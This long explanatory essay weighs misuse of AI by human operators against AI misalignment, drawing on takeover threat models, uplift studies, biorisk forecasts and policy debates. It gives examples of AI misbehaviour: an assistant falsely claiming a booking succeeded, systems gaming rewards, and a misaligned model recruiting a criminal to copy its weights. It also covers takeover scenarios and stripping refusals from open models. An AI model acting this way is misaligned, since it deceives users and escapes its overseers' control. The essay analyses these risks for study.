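# Human operators as the channel of danger from AI models that know much but act poorly

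## What a model that knows much but does little can add to a harmful plan

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, made such programs familiar to the public. Because the training text touches on almost every subject people write about, one model can explain a tax rule, summarise a medical paper and draft a short computer program. The early chatbots were much weaker at completing a task from start to finish. They stopped after each answer, so a person had to decide what to ask next, judge the reply and do whatever it recommended.

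Developers have since connected language models to web browsers, programming tools and other software, and let them run in a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. These systems are called AI agents. Language models therefore had broad knowledge before they could work independently for long periods.

A model that knows a lot but cannot persist at a task can do little harm alone, yet it may help a human operator who means harm and who supplies the goal, the plan and the persistence. Much of the older writing on dangerous AI instead pictured a machine that pursues its own aims against human wishes.

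### Misuse, misalignment, agency and uplift

Misuse means using an AI model to cause harm intentionally. For example, a man misuses a chatbot if he has it write a letter in the style of his neighbour's bank to trick the neighbour into giving up a password.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not want. For example, an assistant program that was rewarded in training whenever users seemed satisfied might tell a user that it had booked a restaurant table when the booking had failed.

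*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where it is the AI system. The distinction is practical because the two call for different defences. Against a hostile user, a developer can monitor accounts, restrict access and train the model to refuse, measures known together as safeguards. Against a misaligned model, the developer needs better supervision during training and tight limits on what the model can access afterwards. The paper classes harm that a system causes through ignorance separately, as mistakes.

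Real cases can mix the categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the company's computers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, that a person could also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over such systems.

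Agency is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and correct course when needed. A guidebook to Lisbon has no agency, but a travel agent does. If the Friday flight is full, she books Saturday instead and changes the hotel booking to match. A program that does the same has agency in this sense, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. Agency comes in degrees, and a system may reliably complete tasks that take five steps but fail at tasks that take fifty.

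Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Suppose that 100 people must each complete an unfamiliar tax return. Fifty may use only the web (the internet-only group), and the other fifty may also use a chatbot. If 20 people in the internet-only group and 30 in the chatbot group get the return right, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the chatbot group's success rate divided by the internet-only group's, is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The comparison group gets the web because a patient person can already find much of what a chatbot supplies there.

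Measured uplift applies only to the task that the researchers tested. Law, treaties and the danger of spreading harmful information keep them from asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. How much a model would help someone build a real weapon has to be inferred from those results.

### The parts of a harmful project

Any sizable harmful project has several parts, and a model may help with some and be useless for others. A counterfeiter, for example, needs intent, knowledge of how genuine banknotes differ from ordinary print, a plan that puts the work in order, persistence through weeks of bad copies, materials that shops do not sell freely, and the manual skill to use them. He also has to avoid detection, both while he makes the notes and while he spends them. The table shows who could supply each part if the model were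 a 2023 chatbot that answered questions and had no tools.

| Part | The model of 2023 | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | The aim, and the willingness to hurt others for it |
| Knowledge | Explanations of published material, fitted to the question, with errors mixed in | The right questions, and some way to check the answers |
| Planning | A draft list of steps, revised on request | The facts of the situation, the choice between options, the discovery that a step has failed |
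| Persistence | Nothing between one request and the next | Repeated attempts over weeks or months |
| Materials | General information on what the work requires | Money, purchases, a place to work |
| Manual skill | Descriptions of technique | Practice |
| Avoiding detection | General advice | Discretion throughout, including towards the company that runs the model |

Knowledge was the main thing the model could add to a harmful plan, and OpenAI treated it as a possible danger at the time. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits an expert for "red teaming" on non-proliferation and national security, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful output from the model before release. The operator still had to check what the model said, because chatbots give confident wrong answers, and a beginner would follow a bad instruction that a trained chemist would spot.

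Using a model can raise or lower the risk of detection. Someone who puts incriminating questions to a chatbot on a company's servers may leave a record there, and the company may be watching for such questions. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private hardware, removes that risk, and users can also strip out its built-in refusals.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Bengio and colleagues report that models released since 2023 can supply some of it. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. A person still has to do the physical work, and the same survey notes that some experts still see serious barriers for beginners in getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

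A small calculation shows why the list matters. Suppose that a person already has the intent, that the project fails if any other part fails, and that the parts succeed or fail independently. The chance of success is then the product

P = knowledge × planning × persistence × materials × manual skill × avoiding detection.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, P is 0.0003, or 3 successes in 10,000 attempts. If a chatbot raises the knowledge term from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, P rises to 0.0012, or 12 in 10,000. The risk ratio is 4, but any single attempt is still almost certain to fail. Whether the ratio or the low chance of success matters more depends on how many people try and how much damage one success does. If manual skill were zero, P would be zero no matter how much knowledge the chatbot added.

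The assumption that the parts are independent is the weak point. Someone who understands the work buys the right materials the first time, and someone very persistent can make up for poor instructions. Help with one part can therefore improve the others, so the product may understate what a good adviser adds.

### Oracles, and the person who asks

Philosophers thought about question-answering machines, which they called oracles, long before ChatGPT. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's online encyclopedia for the AI safety community, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle seemed to offer the benefits of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, without letting it loose. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that even this narrow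 design presents considerable challenges. The paper is about controlling the machine, and it discusses physical isolation, which questions are safe to ask, and the chance that the oracle would manipulate the people who talk to it. In that last case the danger already comes through the person asking the questions, but the harmful aim is the machine's.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes an oracle, which answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts by itself in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for a reading group, includes the point that an oracle might be misused even if it works exactly as intended. Anonymous reading notes on the book say that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage and offers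 limited protection against the operator's own foolishness. On this view, how dangerous a perfectly obedient and truthful oracle is depends on the power of its answers and the character of whoever asks. Bostrom adds that how the three designs rank for safety is less obvious than it looks, partly because some of them make everything depend on a single human.

In her commentary, Grace treats goal-directedness and human oversight as rough substitutes: "The more you direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself." If the machine does not hold the goal and steer towards it, the person must. A chatbot's lack of agency therefore does not prevent a harmful project if the operator has enough agency to direct it. Grace also notes that the person must be present to give instructions, and that human attention is slow and costly. This limits a criminal, since one operator can steer only so many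 projects at once.

In the older passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and pick the few useful answers out of a vast number of useless ones. Language models are evidence against part of this argument. They gained their wide knowledge by training to predict text, and a 2023 chatbot answered well on thousands of subjects with little sign of pursuing anything beyond the reply. But Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence, and a chatbot that makes elementary mistakes is weak evidence about that.

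Bostrom also thought that the ability to build a good oracle would probably allow its builders to make a generally capable AI, and this remark from the book has held up better. In a retrospective on the book, Quillette (2024) calls ChatGPT an oracle and classes OpenAI's Custom GPTs, versions that users could link to actions in other software, as genies. The labels are generous, since Bostrom had far stronger systems in mind, but the short gap between the two products fits his view. Custom GPTs arrived in November 2023, one year after ChatGPT.

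### Knowledge and agency as separate dimensions

In 2023, an AI researcher proposed a scheme that also separates general knowledge from agency, offering it as a rough aid to judgement. General knowledge means how much of the world the system's training covered. A system has agency, in the scheme's demanding sense, if it steers the world towards some narrow set of outcomes over a long period. Classifying systems on both dimensions gives four kinds.

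A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has neither general knowledge nor agency. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, pursues its goal with superhuman skill, but only on the board, so it is not a threat to anyone. GPT-4 had more general knowledge than most people but hardly any agency. Only a system with a lot of both could plausibly take over from humans, and it would also need some means of acting on the world. Even a brilliant planner would find it very hard to achieve much if it could only output moves in noughts and crosses.

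The scheme treats misuse and takeover as separate risks. Takeover requires a misaligned system, but misuse would remain possible even if alignment were completely solved, because a model that faithfully serves its user would also serve one who wants to kill people. The scheme's originator thought misuse was a large and somewhat neglected problem, but one that law and existing institutions could broadly handle. On the map, misuse becomes possible as soon as a model's knowledge is high, since the operator supplies the agency. If the model has agency too, the operator needs less patience and skill, so misuse is easiest in the same corner of the map where takeover becomes possible.

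The scheme's weakness is that it treats a model's position as a fixed property of the model. Agency depends partly on the surrounding system, and a developer can add some of it with tools and a loop. Training then adds more. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of programming task that agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour in the year before February 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents are also often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying model running as a chatbot.

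### What "the risk moved to misuse" can mean

People who say that the danger has moved from misalignment to misuse may mean that the danger from misuse grew, that the danger from misalignment shrank, or only that misuse came first. A forecaster in 2014 might have expected ten units of harm from each over the coming decades, starting at about the same time. The first claim would raise her misuse estimate, the second would lower her misalignment estimate, and the third would change only her timing.

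If misuse grew, she should raise her figure for misuse, say to twenty, but she can leave her figure for misalignment at ten and both dates unchanged. The Singapore document reports that incidents related to misuse and user safety are increasing. It also links the popular new agents to alignment concerns, so misuse and misalignment could both be growing. Rising incident counts are weak evidence by themselves, because the number of users has risen too.

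Suppose instead that the forecaster cuts her second figure, for misalignment, from ten to two and keeps the first. Misuse then rises from half of the expected harm to ten twelfths, about 83%, although the danger from misuse has not changed. In practice, lowering the second figure may raise the first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They also argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid this, so a developer might be able to reduce misalignment without adding to the risk of misuse.

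If misuse only came first, both figures stay at ten, but the harm from misalignment begins later, say by a decade. During that decade, human operators are behind nearly every recorded harm, and an observer could easily conclude that misalignment had been a false alarm. The evidence in early 2026 fit this pattern. Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented. They judged that loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which systems of that time could not do, though the relevant abilities were improving.

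Records of frauds and attacks can provide evidence that misuse grew or came first, but they cannot show that misalignment decreased. That would require observing what systems do once they have enough agency to act on a bad goal.

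## The argument that the danger now comes through people

Some people who think the danger now comes mainly through human operators fear misaligned machines as much as ever, while others think the danger from such machines has shrunk.

### Sharing out the dangerous properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote an influential argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity, lists three properties that a dangerous system would combine. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, the ability to make and carry out plans towards its objectives, using a model of the world to predict the results. The third is strategic awareness, which would let it judge fairly accurately what would happen if it gained more computing power or stopped people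 from switching it off.

The combination is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. A system told to cure a disease does better with more laboratories and fails if someone switches it off halfway. Unlike a hazard such as nuclear contamination, a system with faulty goals therefore has a reason to resist correction.

In October 2025, an essayist accepted Carlsmith's list of properties but argued that a single system need not have all three. Humans can already plan and judge strategy, as they do when running a factory or an election campaign, and many want power. Someone who obtains a model with advanced capability can therefore supply the planning and strategic judgment, and the model need not have any goals of its own. If advanced capability arrives years before agency, a catastrophe directed by a human could come years before one directed by a machine.

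The essayist makes the point by adapting a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which a system with all three properties tries to make as many paperclips as possible and converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the system is superb at optimising but cannot plan strategically or understand its situation, so its human operator does both. He writes plans that use its strengths, takes over whenever a step calls for strategic judgement, hides the work from outsiders and expands it as his power grows, until he rules everyone else. The essayist counts this as an existential catastrophe even if the operator survives, because the rest of humanity permanently loses control of its future and he may not want to keep them alive.

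The story is not quite convincing. Skill at making paperclips would not give anyone power over billions of people, and the skills that would, such as persuasion, involve a good deal of planning. Carlsmith even includes strategic planning under advanced capability, so it is hard to separate what the operator contributes from what the model does. The essayist's other example is more convincing. An intelligence agency has a model that is extremely good at breaking into computer networks and influencing the public, and the agency's officers decide whom to target and when to lie low. Stuxnet, the American cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency either. But it also shows how much work people can have to do, since it took years of human planning and intelligence work.

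A critic could say that the operator and the model together are an agent with all three properties, so the essayist has only redrawn the boundary of Carlsmith's dangerous system. The essayist replies that the boundary has practical consequences. Police and courts know how to deal with people, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a powerful machine has safe goals. An operator also has to communicate with the system and move resources, which investigators may notice, and he can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

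The critic is right about the definition, and "catastrophe without agency" would be a misleading name for a plot led by a determined human. The reply about police is sound, but the one about detection is weaker, because one man running an open-weight model on his own computer may leave very few traces, unlike an intelligence agency. Neither point affects the argument about timing, since the human operators already exist.

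### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, puts less weight on who does the planning. His talk *ASI existential risk*, published in April 2025, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen (2025) thinks the debate about machines escaping human control has distracted people from a more basic problem: "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." As a result, he thinks, people who find a machine takeover far-fetched wrongly conclude that ASI is safe.

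Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI for help making and releasing a deadly virus. He argues that training the system to refuse would not be enough, because armed forces and some open-source groups will want versions without such limits, and other people will strip the limits out. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. When sceptics point out that the information is already in the scientific literature, he replies that putting published knowledge together is much of what an outstanding scientist does.

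Other sceptics doubt that anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen's counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits. In the 1990s its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about, and their attacks killed dozens of people.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will cope. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and ASI can help with both. He agrees that people have usually solved the problems of new technology as they arose, and he expects this to continue in the short term. But he worries that ASI could produce discoveries faster than institutions can adapt. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never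 go off.

The story of the cultist raises the question of whether a technology could exist that is so destructive, and so cheap and easy to make, that a few people could end humanity with it. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". He takes the underlying idea from Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. The technology need not be cheap in Bostrom's version, and Nielsen acknowledges in a June 2025 postscript that his own version, in which it is cheap and easy to make, is more extreme.

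Nobody has found a recipe for ruin, though Nielsen discusses some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Another is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get.

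The number of people who could use such a technology makes a large difference. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if he could, which makes 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If the job takes the resources of a superpower, those 800 hardly matter. But suppose that each of them can make one attempt, with the same invented chance of success as the harmful project described earlier, 3 in 10,000. The chance that at least one succeeds is

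1 − (1 − 0.0003)^800 ≈ 21%.

If a chatbot raises each person's chance to 12 in 10,000, the figure becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0012)^800 ≈ 62%.

By the following year, Nielsen (2026) was asking in *Which Future?* how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, though this took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on one perfect weapon waiting to be discovered.

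There is still little evidence that a true recipe for ruin exists, as Nielsen acknowledges. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks the hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove the other wrong. His argument is strongest as a conditional: if such technologies exist and ASI makes them easier to find, then keeping the ASI obedient does not solve the problem. The argument applies much less to today's models, which he deliberately sets aside.

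Nielsen mostly agrees with the objection that every powerful technology is dangerous in bad hands. Quantum mechanics helped to produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and he does not see how people could have had one without the other. He singles out AI because it could speed up discovery and reduce the expertise that destructive projects require. The October essayist adds that a single model can help in many fields, that copying it costs almost nothing, and that models keep improving.

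Copying is the most convincing of these differences. A thief can copy a model's stolen weights as often as he likes and pass the copies on, which he cannot do with a stolen warhead. Breadth is less convincing, because a good library is broad too. It matters only if the model helps people do harm that they could not do with the library, and experiments have to settle that. Improvement does not set models apart, since other technologies improve too, but it is a reason to repeat those experiments.

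The objection shows that the problem is old, but an old problem can still be large. Nielsen's favourite example is fire. One person with a match can cause many deaths and enormous damage, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost another $55 billion to fire. People protected themselves by changing building materials and setting up fire services, rather than by making matches harmless, and Nielsen thinks that dangerous uses of AI call for similar defences outside the model.

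### Why an obedient model is not enough

A fully aligned model would still serve a user who wants to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this could be catastrophic with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. Catastrophic misuse seems to require some alignment, because an operator who cannot control such a system cannot use it to carry out a deliberate plan. Their concern extends well beyond lone fanatics to people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI, who could take power covertly or manipulate a population into welcoming them as leaders.

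Large crimes also usually need accomplices, and accomplices sometimes refuse. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen recalls Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who on separate occasions chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. Someone who can replace his subordinates with obedient software no longer faces the risk that they will refuse.

Nielsen argues that even if developers train a model to help only with harmless requests, someone will always be able to produce a version without the restriction. One of his examples is Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model then did extremely badly when prompted to generate human-infecting viruses. But they also released the model and the training code openly, and they warn that further training may undo the precaution. Gene therapists have good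 reasons to do that training, because they need viruses that can enter human cells.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work can increase the danger by making AI more profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, made ChatGPT polite enough for the mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards ASI. His colleague Steve Byrnes objects that if a single ASI ends up dominating the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies will pay for anyway. But although companies profit from models that behave well in front of customers, they may not spend enough on finding hidden aims in much stronger systems.

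Nielsen also denies that he is worried about misuse rather than ASI with goals of its own. He regards loss of control as a special case of a broader danger. His argument therefore raises the estimate of harm through people without changing the estimate of harm from misaligned machines.

### The optimists' estimate

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, in which humans lose control of an AGI, by about a factor of ten. They do not estimate the chance of a malicious actor catastrophe, in which humans deliberately use an AGI to cause the disaster.

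They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly queries a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose residents were language agents. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

Earlier AI systems often learned the wrong goal from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. Other researchers trained a system to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would avoid both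 mistakes, because its designer can state the real goal in English and the language model has enough common sense to interpret it. People can also read the agent's plans and stop it if it starts to seek power.

They apply this to Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies four probabilities on the assumption that someone builds AGI. Each row of the table assumes that the rows above it are true. One version of their calculation divides a probability by ten for a "very substantial" reduction and halves it for a "moderate" one. The more cautious version cuts it by 50% and 25%, respectively.

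| Step | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Cautious cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than an unsafe system that performs similarly | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

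The large cuts reduce the risk by a factor of about 200 and the cautious ones by about five, so the headline figure of ten lies between them.

A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could easily conclude that misuse is now the bigger danger, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe from malicious actors is 2% and that language agents do not change it. Misuse is then about a sixth of the total risk if the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is Carlsmith's 10%, about half if it is 1.9%, and nearly all of it if it is 0.05%. Language agents might also raise the 2%, since a program that faithfully follows written goals will follow a criminal's too.

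The weak point is the assumption that the language model does not know it is running an agent. A reader of the post objected that developers would train models specifically for long tasks as agents, which would bring back the old problem of goals learned from rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they do not count such a system as a language agent, and that they claim only that some ways of building agents are safer. This defends their argument about design but not their estimate of a tenfold reduction, which also depends on developers choosing the safer design. Developers have since trained models directly to work as agents, much as the reader expected, so the estimate is poor evidence that the danger from misalignment has shrunk by anything close to that much.

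### What experts expected in biology

There is no comparable estimate for deliberate harm in general, but researchers have asked about one of the most feared cases, a human-caused epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

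| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a change from one such epidemic in about 330 years to one in about 67. It adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). The last row is the risk if companies keep the most advanced models off the open market and protect them against users who try to get round their refusals, and if the major economies make sellers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. With these measures, the risk falls almost to its starting level. This supports the October essayist's claim that society has ways of dealing with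 human-directed harm, but the measures on models would do little about dangerous models that are already open.

The experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should then have been 1.5%.

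Later forecasters did not go that high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which the institute began after August 2025. Their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it suggests that people find the idea of a model passing a virology test more alarming before it happens than after. A forecaster who imagines such a model may also assume that AI has advanced in many other ways, which would raise the forecast by more than that ability alone would.

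The forecasters behind the later median disagreed widely, with a quarter at 0.005% or below and a quarter at 1% or above. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, so even the 0.3% estimate covers more than misuse.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. By then they knew that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The researchers also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the novices with AI models succeeded, against 5% of those with only the internet. On that assumption, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters judged that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only about double the yearly risk of an outbreak.

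## The argument that knowledge was seldom the obstacle

If most would-be attackers fail for reasons other than ignorance, it makes sense that a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would add so little risk. Attackers might never get the materials, fall out with their accomplices or give up after a month of failed attempts. A model that supplies knowledge then removes an obstacle that seldom stopped them, and the danger from misuse has grown much less than the breadth of a chatbot's answers suggests.

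The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. This implies that a group with only the internet would do about as well as a group that also had a model.

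They also consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They therefore give misuse more weight than misalignment mainly because they think misalignment is unlikely. They do not claim that AI has made misuse much worse.

### Defending where attacks land

Narayanan and Kapoor call the training of models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix it. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the rest of the plan is in the operator's software. An operator can also split an attack into steps that each look innocent, and a developer who blocked all such steps would also block a great deal of honest work. Giving the model access to the user's files and search history would supply some of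 the missing context, but it would also create a new store of private data for thieves to steal.

Proponents of this argument do not want developers to drop refusals, which deter casual offenders. But they think the main defences belong further along, where an attack would land. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browser makers can block malicious sites, and sellers of biological supplies can check who is buying. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

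The argument from context is convincing for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. It is less convincing for weapons, because someone who asks for complete instructions reveals a good deal about his purpose. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask, and a company could check who they are. The operator could still break the project into harmless-looking questions, but he would have to understand it well enough to divide it correctly, and the novices who need the most help are the least able to do that.

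Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI too. Google has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software to help its engineers find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If developers trained models to be useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose this help while determined attackers trained their own models. The argument applies only partly to biology, because a software company can release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone.

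### Resilience or nonproliferation

The essay contrasts two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also worry that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. The dominance of Microsoft Windows created a similar problem in the 2000s, when it helped computer worms spread.

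The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought AI's risks justified extraordinary government action. In a 2026 reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their reasons for expecting slow effects on jobs do not apply to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to retrain its staff and redesign its work. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society prepares.

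They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. That physical bottleneck made nonproliferation at least partly enforceable, although it still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to keep tightening its controls, perhaps to the point of deciding which research people may publish.

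One of their precedents concerns dangerous knowledge directly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The American government also tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

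By 2026 the dispute had reached Washington. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, some members of the administration suggested strict licensing of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the one that requires safety trials for new drugs.

Resilience is also difficult, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, and the American federal government is not known for organising such work well. Their example of the early internet is only partly reassuring. People learned to defend computers without restricting access to them, but for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A similar period of weak defences against biological weapons could kill many people.

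A delay of a few months may also be worth having if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could serve this purpose. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further. It recommends stronger cyber defences and public health plans, but also delaying and restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers. It argues that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". If the delay does little harm and hospitals are slow to prepare, combining the two policies is more sensible than adopting either alone.

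The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, answered their first essay within months. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, grants that filters and monitoring would be enough if AI stayed weak. To explain why these defenses would later fail, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. A good password protects people from everyone else, but nothing protects them from Mossad. A superintelligent AI would belong with Mossad, so the group focuses on making sure that such a system never wants to attack.

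The adversary in that passage is the AI itself, so the passage does not refute the claim that mail filters stop a fraudster with a chatbot. But part of its reasoning also applies to human attackers. Ordinary defences rely on each attacker having limited time and skill, and they would weaken if a model gave ordinary criminals more of both.

AI Futures Project writers also question whether wider access to AI makes society more resilient. They ask whether a government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would find it easier to deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good objection to treating the open release of models as a form of resilience, but it doesn't apply to better-defended hospitals or stricter checks on biological supplies, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

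### Why weapons programmes failed

Biological weapons offer the best historical test of how much people can do with written knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) that a programme advances only as fast as its members can create scientific and technical knowledge and pass it on to one another. She teaches biodefence at George Mason University and interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her research.

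Much of what these scientists needed to pass on was tacit. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview from the early years of ChatGPT, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. Soviet researchers tested the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread, and their measurements were so high that Western scientists suspected they were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the researchers visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick of greasing the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team then needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

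The weapons programmes had the same trouble on a larger scale. One Soviet facility opened with leading civilian scientists and experienced weapons scientists to train them, yet the staff took about five years to acquire the expertise they needed. Veterans of the American programme said it took them about two decades.

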